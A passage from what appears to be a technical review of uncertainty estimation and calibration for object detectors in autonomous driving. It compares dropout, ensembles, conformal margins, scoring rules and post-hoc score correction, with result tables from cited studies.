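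The overlap requirement also limits how much disagreement the method can measure. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, have an overlap of (1 − s)/(1 + s). Feng and colleagues required an overlap of 0.9, which allows a shift of about 5 per cent, or less than one pixel for a pedestrian 14 pixels wide. If the boxes from two passes differ by more than this, the software treats them as two objects, each with a small variance, and the estimate leaves out the disagreement between them.

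A looser requirement merges neighbouring objects into one group. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Query2Uncertainty* that grouping often combined adjacent traffic cones and barriers in crowded city scenes. Yang and colleagues saw groups containing more boxes than there were sets, sometimes because neighbouring objects had been merged and sometimes because one set contained two boxes for the same object. Allowing each group only one box from each set made their results slightly worse, because the duplicates then became ghost objects.

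Step 4 lowers the scores of ghosts that appear in only one set, but it can also lower the score of a real pedestrian. If only one of five sets contains the pedestrian, with a score of 0.9, the final score is 0.18. A detection threshold of 0.3, which Yang and colleagues used in some of their measurements, would remove that box. The planner would then receive no box and no information that the sets disagreed.

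If the detector misses an object in every pass, it produces no boxes for that object, so there is no variance to measure. Feng and colleagues describe a later method by Miller and colleagues that compares the network's raw outputs at fixed positions in the image, before duplicate boxes are removed. This avoids matching boxes across passes, and the raw outputs exist even where the detector reports nothing. But nearly all of the positions contain only background, so engineers would still need a way to tell which ones contain a missed object.

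Another weakness of dropout is that the spread depends on the dropout rate. Switching off more units makes the passes differ more, whether or not the image is unfamiliar, and can also reduce accuracy. Feng and colleagues chose a rate of 10 per cent because higher rates reduced average precision (AP) by as much as 10 per cent.

### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

To build an ensemble, engineers train about five networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights and with the training images in a different order. At run time, every network processes the image, and software matches the boxes as it does for dropout. Differences between the networks are usually more informative than differences between dropout passes, because each network was trained separately. Five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, and running them on parallel hardware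 saves time but not money or power.

Gaps in the training images also affect every network trained on them, so all five may give the same wrong answer, as the detectors in the NIST tests did for the altered stop sign.

Yang and colleagues get several sets of detections from one transformer detector of the DETR family. These detectors start from a list of learned vectors called queries, each of which can produce one detection. One training method uses five separate groups of queries and normally discards four of them after training. Yang and colleagues keep all five and block any exchange of information between them, so a single pass gives five sets of detections. Dropout can be added by switching off different units for each group.

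The comparison used Cityscapes street scenes, with and without simulated fog that limited visibility to 150 metres. The metric was probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when labels are correct and the spread of the position estimates fits the true box.

| Method | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog | Decoder time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
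| Dropout, five sets at once | 18.9 | 17.7 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Ensemble of five decoders | 19.3 | 17.5 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| Five query groups | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| Query groups with dropout | 21.4 | 19.1 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

The ensemble's confidence scores matched its accuracy best, particularly in fog, but the combination of query groups and dropout had the highest PDQ and took about a third of the ensemble's decoder time. The times leave out the encoder, which turns the image into features and which all the methods shared. Five complete networks would have needed far more computation than this ensemble. Yang and colleagues did not test a variance output, which needs the least computation of the competing methods and performed best in other comparisons.

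### Does running the network several times pay?

Feng and colleagues' 2020 comparison is still useful because all the methods use the same RetinaNet detector and were trained on the same street images. The table shows AP, PDQ, the average Gaussian loss for box coordinates (lower is better) and speed on a 2017 graphics card.

| Method | AP | PDQ | Box loss | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
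| Ordinary detector | 28.6 | not measured | not measured | 22.0 |
| Variance output | 28.5 | 33.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Variance output, overlapping boxes fused | 28.7 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Variance output and ten dropout runs | 27.5 | 32.3 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| Five networks with variance outputs | 29.2 | 33.2 | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Ten dropout runs, no variance output | 28.1 | 18.2 | 2,806.5 | 2.5 |

Dropout without a variance output did badly because its variances were far too small. When σ is 0.1 pixels and the real error is 5 pixels, the first term of the loss is already 1,250. The few boxes that survive duplicate removal and strict matching are nearly identical, so σ is probably tiny. This barely affected AP, which ignores the variances.

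Adding dropout to a network with variance outputs made the estimates slightly worse, and using an ensemble hardly changed them. The estimates improved most when the software statistically combined overlapping candidate boxes into one box with one variance, instead of deleting all but the highest-scoring box.

Feng and colleagues concluded that repeated runs were not worth the extra computation. They suggested that training on 70,000 images had left little epistemic uncertainty. That explanation fits the ordinary test images, but ensembles also brought no substantial gain on the Lyft recordings, where AP for cars and people fell from about 41 to 6. Feng and colleagues measured box uncertainty only for boxes with an overlap above 0.7, which excluded most of the detections where a warning about position would have mattered.

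More recent 3D detectors show an even larger gap. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a DETR-style detector on nuScenes, once with six cameras and once with lidar, and checked how often the true centre of an object fell inside the intervals implied by the variances. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 50, the worst possible figure. At 0, 50 per cent intervals contain 50 per cent of the true values, 90 per cent intervals contain 90 per cent, and so on.

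| Method | Camera: miscalibration | Camera: AP | Lidar: miscalibration | Lidar: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 4.4 | 38.3 | 4.7 | 54.5 |
| Six dropout runs | 35.9 | 36.9 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Six networks | 28.9 | 33.2 | 23.1 | 50.8 |

An ensemble usually raises accuracy, so its 5-point loss with cameras suggests a problem in the matching step. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried other ways of grouping the boxes and different numbers of runs, without much success. They also tried measuring how far each box moved between the decoder's six layers in a single pass, which worked about as badly as dropout.

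The comparison is somewhat unfair to dropout and ensembles, because their variances came only from disagreement between boxes. Without an aleatoric part, they were bound to be too small. Feng and colleagues' version, which includes both parts, is fairer. In it, the ensemble roughly matched the variance output but ran at less than half the speed.

Beemelmanns and colleagues got surprisingly good results from a much simpler method, which ignores the network's variances and assumes that each class's variance rises linearly with distance. After they fitted this line to held-out data, the camera detector's miscalibration was 2.4, compared with 1.7 for the variance output after a similar correction for each class. On damaged images the gap was wider, at 7.4 against 3.8. In ordinary conditions, then, an object's class and distance could provide much of what the variance output contributes.

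For a vehicle with limited computing power, the evidence favours a detector that outputs a variance in a single run over methods that need repeated runs. An ensemble can still be useful offline, for example to choose recordings for people to label, because there it does not have to finish before the next frame.

### Familiar features, evidence and gradients

Other methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty without repeated runs. Beemelmanns and colleagues measure how closely each detection resembles correct detections from training. Their detector represents each possible object as a vector of 256 numbers just before it outputs a box. They run the trained detector on the training images, save the vectors of its correct detections and fit a probability density to each class's vectors. At run time, software calculates the density at each new vector. A low density means the object is unfamiliar,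 so the software can enlarge the box variances and make the confidence score less extreme. Held-out data determine the size of these adjustments.

On a data-centre chip, a density model using a mixture of Gaussians took 0.58 milliseconds for 300 vectors. A more flexible neural network took 8.99 milliseconds and gave only slightly better results. On damaged camera images, even the better model added little to an ordinary correction of the scores. The average gap between confidence and precision fell from 13.0 to 7.4 percentage points with the ordinary correction and to 7.2 with density. The benefit was larger with training data from Boston and test data from Singapore, where the gap was 5.1 points with the ordinary correction and 3.6 with density. The density method fails when the network maps an unfamiliar object to the same features as a familiar one, as it might with a giraffe and a horse.

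Evidential methods instead train the network to output two positive numbers, a and b, for each class. These define a beta distribution over the probability that the class is correct. The mean is a/(a + b), and the sum a + b represents the amount of evidence. If both numbers are 1, the mean is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the probability could be almost anything. If both are 50, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.05, which suggests that the input is ambiguous but of a familiar kind. Training averages the usual classification loss over the beta distribution and adds a penalty for unsupported evidence.

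Feng and colleagues identified this approach in 2020 as a possible replacement for repeated runs, since it needs one pass and only a few more outputs. A detector that scores every cell of a map around the vehicle can also output evidence for cells where it reports no object, which could reveal some missed objects. But the penalty applies only to training examples, so nothing forces the network to output little evidence for an object unlike any of them.

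Gradients are a third source of uncertainty estimates. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) treats each detected box as though it were the correct answer and calculates how much training on it would change the network's weights. A large change suggests that the prediction fits poorly with what the network has learned. The calculation for each box includes only overlapping candidates of the same class, because otherwise it would count every other object in the image as a mistake. A small separate model, trained on labelled examples, converts summaries of the changes, such as their mean and maximum, into a probability that the detection is correct.

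On KITTI, with a Faster R-CNN detector, the gradient method ranked a random correct detection above a random wrong one 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 97.9 per cent for the ordinary confidence score and 93.4 per cent for dropout sampling. Calculating the gradients takes about as many operations as dropout sampling, but they must be calculated one box at a time, whereas dropout runs can go in parallel. The gradient method is also weak at detecting confident errors. With the standard classification loss, the gradient at the logit of the chosen class is the score minus 1, so a wrong label with a score of 0.99 produces a gradient of magnitude only 0.01 at that logit.

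### Running the detector on altered copies

Altering the image instead of the network requires no retraining. Sahu and colleagues' check for ghost objects, which recolours each detected object and runs YOLOv8 again, leaves the background alone. After several changes of hue, saturation or brightness, the software calculates

uncertainty = 0.25 × variance of the box + 0.75 × variance of the score,

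where the variance of the box is the average for its centre coordinates, width and height.

Sahu and colleagues chose the two weights by trying many values on their test images, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new images. In practice, they recommend choosing the weights on separate calibration data.

The variance measures how sensitive the detector is to colour, which is not strictly aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus could easily have a low variance, because it still looks like a person in other colours. Changing the hue may also lower a real pedestrian's score, because it makes their skin look unnatural. As with dropout, the method gives no estimate for an object that the detector missed in the original image.

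### Conformal prediction: a margin from past errors

None of these methods guarantees that its variances are the right size. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by measuring a trained detector's errors on labelled images outside its training set. It works with any detector and adds almost no computing time.

Suppose engineers want a margin for the left edge of each box. They run the detector on held-out images, match its boxes to the true ones and record the size of the left-edge error for 99 objects from separate scenes. They sort the errors, and the 90th smallest is 6 pixels. On the road, the software moves the left edge of every new box outwards by 6 pixels. The true edge will lie within 6 pixels of the detector's original edge at least 90 per cent of the time, on average.

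To see why, add the new object's unknown error to the 99 old ones. If the new object comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90 in 100, and in that case it is no larger than 6 pixels. For n errors and a permitted failure rate α, the general rule is to take the error with rank

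(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A target of 99 per cent would use the largest of the 99 errors. A target of 99.9 per cent would need at least 999 errors, because with fewer, the required rank would be higher than the number of errors.

The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. Errors from clear days are not exchangeable with errors in fog, and 99 consecutive frames of the same parked car are not a substitute for 99 separate objects. The errors don't have to follow a Gaussian, and the detector doesn't have to be good, since a poor detector gets wide margins.

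The guarantee is also an average over cases. If 80 per cent of objects are cars, with 97 per cent of their edges covered, and the rest are pedestrians, with 62 per cent covered, overall coverage is 90 per cent. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the average is also taken over possible calibration sets, and that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. With only 99 calibration errors, actual coverage varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each class, but rare classes may have too few examples.

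### From one edge to a whole box

If the margin on each edge holds 90 per cent of the time, as few as 60 per cent of boxes may have all four edges within their margins, because the failures on different edges may never coincide. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard remedy of dividing the permitted failures among the edges. To cover 90 per cent of whole boxes, each edge's margin must hold 97.5 per cent of the time, which means using the 98th smallest of 99 errors. Another option is to record, for each box, the largest outward movement that any of its four edges needs. The 90th smallest of 99 such figures then gives a margin for the whole box.

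A fixed margin does not reflect how hard each object is to locate. The box around the pedestrian at 50 metres is 34 pixels high. If its top and bottom edges could each be off by 6 pixels, the height could be anything from 22 to 46 pixels, which puts the calculated distance between 37 and 77 metres. The same 6 pixels would hardly matter for a person 10 metres away.

Ries and colleagues therefore divide each held-out error by the σ from a variance output before ranking the errors. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, the margin is 2 pixels for an edge with a σ of 1 and 10 pixels for an edge with a σ of 5. The guarantee holds even if σ is inaccurate, but a poor σ makes the margins wider on average than they need to be.

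Both versions were tested with a 90 per cent guarantee for each edge of a box, which gives only a 60 per cent guarantee for the whole box. The tests on CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes, used a detector trained on BDD.

| Test images | Boxes covered, fixed margin | Boxes covered, scaled margin | Overlap, fixed margin | Overlap, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
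| BDD | 74% | 72% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Coverage was well above 60 per cent because errors on different edges of a box often occur together. Overlap is measured between the true box and the widened one, so scaling gave tighter boxes with a small loss of coverage. Even so, at an overlap of 0.46, a widened box that contains the object typically has about twice the object's area. A planner that treated all of that space as occupied might leave little room to drive.

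CODA's scenes were unfamiliar to the detector, but the calibration and test cases came from random splits of the same dataset, so they were still exchangeable. The result therefore doesn't show that conformal margins remain valid when conditions change. A vehicle that used its BDD margins in CODA's scenes would have no coverage guarantee.

The corrections need not be symmetrical. *TriCCOT*, a 2026 detector for objects in space, corrects each edge of the box separately and can move an edge inwards if the detector tends to place it too far out. It uses the adjusted boxes to crop the image for a classifier, which does worse when part of the object is cut off.

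Ordinary boxes cut off part of an object more often than their AP suggests. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), two YOLO detectors scored 0.77 and 1.31 per cent on a version of AP that also requires the box to contain the whole runway. An aircraft that looks for runway markings only inside such a box could miss some of them.

Conformal prediction can also be applied to class labels, so that the detector gives a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that includes the true class at a chosen rate. Ries and colleagues aimed for a rate of 99 per cent on KITTI, and their sets contained 1.8 classes on average. For each object, they then used the widest box margin for any class in the set. They left BDD and CODA out of this test because less certain labels would have produced large sets and very wide boxes.

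### Objects with no box to widen

Errors in box edges are defined only for objects that the detector found. If it finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and the widened boxes fully contain 90 per cent of those, the system has covered only 72 of the 100. A guarantee for detected boxes can therefore be valid even when the detector misses a fifth of the pedestrians.

Andéol and colleagues account for missed objects by setting the detection threshold before they set the margins. In the simplest version, they lower the threshold until the detector keeps enough boxes in the held-out images. An image with five objects and four boxes has a shortfall of 0.2. For 99 images and a permitted average of 10 per cent, the shortfalls can total at most 9, because the calculation allows for a complete failure on the next image, which would give (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1. They then set the margins using the boxes that remain.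 They compare each true object with its nearest box, so a missed pedestrian counts as a large error instead of being left out.

A loss that only counts boxes does not account for their positions, so three ghost objects can offset three missed pedestrians. Other versions of the loss take position into account. The procedure also assumes that the detector gives at least one box per image at the lowest threshold, or one per object if the matching is one to one. Lowering the threshold cannot help if the network produced no box near a pedestrian. The nearest box might be 300 pixels away, and a margin wide enough to cover that distance would be useless for driving.

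## Checking whether the uncertainty estimate is right

Unlike conformal margins, which carry a guarantee as long as conditions stay the same, confidence scores and predicted variances have to be checked against labelled recordings because they carry no guarantee. Average precision (AP) can't be used to check whether confidence scores are right, because halving every score would leave it unchanged.

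Detectors with the same AP can differ in how much their confidence scores should be trusted. *Beyond Classification* (2023) reports that RetinaNet and FCOS, two common detectors, had the same AP on medium-sized objects, but the scores from FCOS were better calibrated.

### Calibration error and what it leaves out

The usual measure is detection expected calibration error. Testers sort the detections into bins by confidence score. In each bin, they take the gap between the average score and the share of detections that are correct (the precision). They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more detections:

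calibration error = sum over bins of (detections in bin / all detections) × |average score − precision|.

Suppose 100 detections have a score of 0.9 and 70 of them are correct, while another 100 have a score of 0.6 and 60 are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half of the detections, so the error is the average of the two gaps, 0.1. Many papers multiply this by 100 and report 10.

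Missed objects do not enter the sum because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, they have no confidence score. If the same images also contained 50 pedestrians that the detector never reported, the error would still be 0.1. This matters most in bad conditions. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that a badly degraded image may produce few detections or none, which leaves hardly anything to measure.

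Adding low-scoring boxes can also lower the calibration error without improving the detector. Suppose the example had 800 more one-pixel boxes, each with a score of 0. All of them are wrong, so the gap between their score and their accuracy is 0, and the error falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, padded a detector's output with such boxes and found that the calibration error fell while AP did not change. Real detectors already produce many low-scoring boxes. For example, ATSS gave 86.4 detections per image on COCO, where an image has 7.3 labelled objects on average.

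Discarding boxes can also make the calibration error small. A detector that reported one nearby car per image, always correctly and with a score of 0.99, would have an error of 0.01 while missing everything else. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) studies this problem in the DETR family, whose members output hundreds of boxes per image. Training gives one box per object a calibrated score and pushes the scores of the other boxes towards zero, even if they are well placed. The measured calibration therefore depends on which boxes the software keeps. The paper proposes an object-level calibration error, which groups the detections by real object, so that a missed pedestrian increases the error.

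Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose detections with a score of 0.8 are correct 95 per cent of the time for nearby cars and 65 per cent of the time for distant ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall precision is 80 per cent and the gap is zero. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore sorts detections by the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height as well as by score. Five bins for each of these five quantities make 3,125 bins, so a test set needs a great many detections to fill them.

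Testers should measure the confidence scores that the rest of the vehicle receives. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN was underconfident about objects before post-processing and overconfident afterwards.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a numerical score to a predicted probability once the true answer is known. The rule is proper if predicting the true probabilities gives the best average score. Suppose 70 per cent of objects with a certain appearance are pedestrians and the rest are cyclists. The table shows the average score for three predicted probabilities of "pedestrian". Negative log-likelihood is −ln of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of "pedestrian" and the outcome, which is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for a cyclist.

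| Stated probability | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Probability given to the true class (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The first two rules are proper, and both give the best result at 0.7. The rule in the last column is improper because it gives the best result for a claim of certainty. A team that tuned its detector with it would end up with overconfident scores.

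Proper scoring rules also reward a detector for telling cases apart, which calibration error does not. A detector that gives 0.7 to all of these objects is perfectly calibrated. A better detector might split them into two equal groups, with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, and give each object its group's probability. It would also be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.15 instead of 0.21.

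For box positions, the energy score is an alternative to negative log-likelihood. Software draws many possible boxes from the predicted distribution and calculates

energy score = average distance from the draws to the true box − half the average distance between two draws.

The two rules treat mistakes about the spread very differently. Here is what each gives for a single edge that the detector has misplaced by 10 pixels:

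| Stated standard deviation | Negative log-likelihood | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50 | 9.4 |
| 10 pixels | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 100 pixels | 4.6 | 23.8 |

Negative log-likelihood penalizes a predicted standard deviation very little for being ten times too large. The energy score penalizes that error more than it penalizes a standard deviation that is ten times too small.

Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, tested whether this affects training. They added variance outputs to three detectors and trained them on COCO with each of the two rules and with a third loss that is not proper. They tested the detectors on COCO, on damaged copies of its images and on 9,351 photographs from another collection, OpenImages. The table gives the calibration error of the box variances, which is zero for perfect calibration.

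| Detector | COCO, trained with log-likelihood | COCO, trained with energy score | OpenImages, trained with log-likelihood | OpenImages, trained with energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| RetinaNet | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Harakeh and Waslander trace the difference to the candidate boxes used in training. DETR and RetinaNet learn from many candidates that barely overlap the object. When trained on these candidates with log-likelihood, they gave large variances to good and bad boxes alike. Faster R-CNN learns from few such candidates, and the choice of loss hardly affected it.

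The large variances did suit badly placed boxes, on which the DETR trained with log-likelihood scored slightly better. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend using both rules, and scoring correct boxes, badly placed boxes and ghosts separately. Separate scoring revealed a fault in RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN that one overall average would have hidden. Both detectors learn their variances mainly from candidates whose overlap with the true box is between 0.5 and 0.9. Below 0.5, the predicted spread shrank as the boxes got worse, so the worst boxes were assigned less uncertainty than mediocre ones.

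In more recent results for driving, neither loss is consistently better. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the two on their 3D detectors, using the 0-to-50 measure of miscalibration. For the object's centre, the camera detector scored 6.9 with the energy score and 4.4 with log-likelihood, while the lidar detector scored 3.4 with the energy score and 4.7 with log-likelihood. On damaged data, log-likelihood was still better for the camera detector, but the lidar results were nearly equal. The advantage that Harakeh and Waslander found appears to depend on the detector, as their own result for Faster R-CNN suggested.

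### Probability-based detection quality

Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, wanted a single number that covers labels, positions, ghosts and missed objects. Their measure is probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which several of the comparisons in the previous section used. The detector gives a Gaussian distribution for the top-left corner of the box and another for the bottom-right corner. From these, software works out the probability that each pixel lies inside the box. The spatial quality of a detection is

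exp(−(foreground loss + background loss)).

The foreground loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the object's pixels. The background loss adds up −ln(1 − probability) over the pixels that the detection wrongly covers outside the true box, and divides the total by the number of pixels in the object. The label quality is the probability given to the true class. Each matched pair of detection and object gets the geometric mean of the two qualities, and

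PDQ = sum of the pair scores / (matched pairs + ghosts + missed objects).

A spatial quality of 0.64 and a label quality of 0.81 give a pair score of 0.72. If an image has two such pairs, plus one false detection and one missed pedestrian, its PDQ is 1.44/4, or 0.36.

An ordinary box does badly on this measure because it has hard edges. Suppose it cuts off a tenth of the object's pixels, and the software gives each of them a 0.0001 probability of belonging to the object. Those pixels add 0.92 to the foreground loss, which limits the spatial quality to at most 0.40. A soft edge that gave them a probability of 0.3 would raise that limit to 0.89. Hall and colleagues found that conventional detectors were overconfident about position, and that a version of SSD with dropout sampling outperformed them.

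PDQ's weakness is that it is not proper. *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019), which describes a contest based on PDQ, defines label quality as the probability given to the true class, which is the improper rule in the table above. The geometric mean reduces the incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it. If spatial quality is fixed, the best probability to report for the objects that are pedestrians 70 per cent of the time is about 0.84.

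According to Harakeh and Waslander, contestants found that PDQ rose when they replaced the class probabilities with complete certainty about one class. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), which describes one entry, presents its adjustments as ways to improve a low PDQ, not as a solution to the underlying problem.

Harakeh and Waslander also showed that PDQ can rank boxes wrongly. They compared a box that was 15 pixels too small on every side with one that was 14 pixels too large, giving both the same variance. The larger box was closer to the truth and did better on both proper scoring rules, but PDQ gave it a spatial quality of 50.0 per cent, against 51.9 per cent for the smaller box. This ranking is wrong for collision avoidance, because the smaller box leaves out part of the obstacle. PDQ is still used, for example in the 2026 comparison of query groups and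 ensembles.

*Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) instead uses a proper scoring rule. The detector gives a probability distribution over whole sets of objects, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the set that was actually present. This penalizes both missing objects and discarding weak evidence. If a pedestrian was present and the detector gave a probability of 0.08 that anyone was there, this adds −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, to the loss. If a threshold had removed that box and nothing else in the output allowed for a pedestrian, the loss would be infinite.

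### Correcting the scores after training

Several research groups have added terms to the training loss to improve detectors' calibration, and reported that this worked better than correcting the confidence scores after training. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that these comparisons were unfair. The comparisons counted only detections with a score above 0.3, and the leading method, Cal-DETR, came first at that threshold but not at others. They also used corrections fitted on a different dataset from the one used for testing.

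One simple correction is Platt scaling, which replaces each score with sigmoid(a × logit + b), where engineers fit a and b on held-out images. Another is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score increases. In the example with 200 detections, it would change 0.9 to 0.7 and leave 0.6 unchanged. If only 50 of the detections with a score of 0.9 had been correct, matching each group's accuracy would have required the function to decrease, so it would instead give both groups their combined accuracy of 110/200, or 0.55. These corrections hardly change the order of the scores, so AP hardly changes either.

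Kuzucu and colleagues applied these corrections to Deformable DETR, a widely used detector, on COCO:

| Version | Calibration error (%) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR (special training) | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another collection | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on held-out COCO images | 1.3 | 44.1 |

On Cityscapes, Cal-DETR's special training lost even its advantage over an ordinary detector with no correction. Earlier papers had trained both detectors too briefly, and reported an error of 13.8 for the ordinary one and 8.4 for Cal-DETR. After longer training on larger images, the errors were 2.9 for the ordinary detector and 4.0 for Cal-DETR.

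These figures measure how often a detection is correct, but not how well its box fits. Oksuz and colleagues had proposed a stricter version, in which the score should equal the precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If detections with a score of 0.9 have a precision of 0.7 and an average overlap of 0.8, the target is 0.56 and the gap is 0.34. The isotonic correction that cut the ordinary error to 1.3 raised this stricter error from 13.2 to 15.7. A single score cannot represent both precision and fit, so a planner that needs the probability that somebody is there should get a score fitted to precision, with the uncertainty about position in a separate output.

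Beemelmanns and colleagues confirmed the main result in 2026 for 3D detectors on driving data. The table shows calibration error in per cent.

| Method | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8.6 | 15.5 |
| Special training (Cal-DETR) | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| Six dropout runs | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| Six networks | 9.1 | 16.0 |
| Isotonic regression, all classes together | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Isotonic regression, one per class | 3.0 | 1.9 |

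Cal-DETR was at a disadvantage because it was designed for 2D images. Correcting each class separately helped strikingly, probably because some classes are much more common than others in city traffic. A single step function for all classes mostly fits the common ones, but this test gave rare classes the same weight.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (November 2026) supports correcting scores after training but points out that this cannot fix a poor rule for deciding which detections are correct. Both training and correction depend on such a rule, usually a minimum overlap. As with a thin cable, a shift of a few pixels can make a usable box around a tiny object, such as a person seen from a drone, count as wrong. The paper argues for judging detections of tiny objects by a distance that accounts for the objects' size.

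### Does the correction survive a change of conditions?

A correction fitted on clear days could be wrong in fog. Kuzucu and colleagues tested this with a variant of the stricter error that compares the score directly with the overlap:

| Test images | Uncorrected (%) | Isotonic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| COCO, damaged | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| Photographs from another collection | 16.4 | 17.2 |
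| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes, damaged | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Cityscapes, simulated fog | 18.5 | 10.0 |

The correction still helped on damaged images, though less than on clean ones, and made results slightly worse on photographs from a different source. Oksuz and colleagues had got better results on new sources. They trained and corrected Faster R-CNN on one set of street images and tested it on another, and the error fell from 26.5 to 9.8. On everyday photographs it fell from 43.3 to 17.7, but for ATSS, whose error was already low, it rose from 15.7 to 16.8. This may be because a correction fitted on one dataset removes gross overconfidence, which carries over between datasets, but is too crude to improve scores that are already fairly good.

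The 2026 tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues gave similar results. With a separate correction for each class, the camera detector's error rose from 3.0 on normal data to 7.4 on damaged data, and the lidar detector's rose from 1.9 to 7.1. Without correction, their errors on damaged data were 13.0 and 22.5. Only the camera detector with a single correction for all classes, whose error was 12.0, came close to its uncorrected error on damaged data, although Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the corrected detectors in general as doing so. The correction is therefore still worth making, but the error measured in normal conditions greatly understates the error in bad ones. The figures for damaged data are averages over ten kinds of damage at three severities, so the error in the worst of them could be much larger.

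A detector can also respond to unfamiliar conditions by rejecting the whole image. Oksuz and colleagues included this in their test, which had about 155,000 images for general use and a similar number for driving. A "self-aware" detector had to reject images that contained none of its classes and give accurate, calibrated detections on the rest, including damaged ones. Their method averages the scores of the three most confident detections and rejects the image if the average is too low.

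This rule separated familiar from unfamiliar images well. In the driving test with Faster R-CNN, it ranked a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one 97.3 per cent of the time. But the unfamiliar images included close-ups of plants and animals and pictures of house numbers, which look nothing like the view from a car. In the general test, the figure was 99.8 per cent for house numbers and only 83.7 per cent for everyday photographs of unknown objects.

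The best overall scores were 43.5 out of 100 for general use and 44.7 for driving, and they were low mainly for reasons other than poor calibration. The best general detector lost most of its marks because it missed objects, reported objects that were not there and misplaced boxes once the images came from a new source. It scored 88.9 for rejecting the right images, and its calibration error was about 16 per cent on ordinary test images and 18 per cent on damaged ones.

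### Weighting errors by their consequences

All the measures so far count a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as a missed van driving away. One remedy is to choose the detection threshold by cost. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it is cheaper on average when

p × cost of a missed object > (1 − p) × cost of a ghost.

If missing an object is nine times as bad as a false detection, the detector should keep any box with at least a 10 per cent chance of being real. A score threshold of 0.1 does this only if the scores are calibrated. If 15 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.05 are real, the threshold discards boxes that it should keep.

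Engineers can rarely put a figure on the harm of discarding a correct detection or keeping a false one. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets them set a target instead. If they decide to keep 95 per cent of the correct detections, for example, software finds the limit on uncertainty that removes the most false detections while meeting that target. They can also fix the share of false detections to remove, and the software then loses as few correct ones as possible. The uncertainty is a weighted sum of the predicted spread of the box and the entropy of the class scores, and an optimiser chooses the weights. On three driving datasets, the method recognised false detections at a rate 36 to 60 per cent higher than conventional approaches.

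Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also work out when discarding uncertain boxes pays at all. To avoid lowering the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, the number of false detections removed must be at least

share of correct detections lost × (correct + false + missed).

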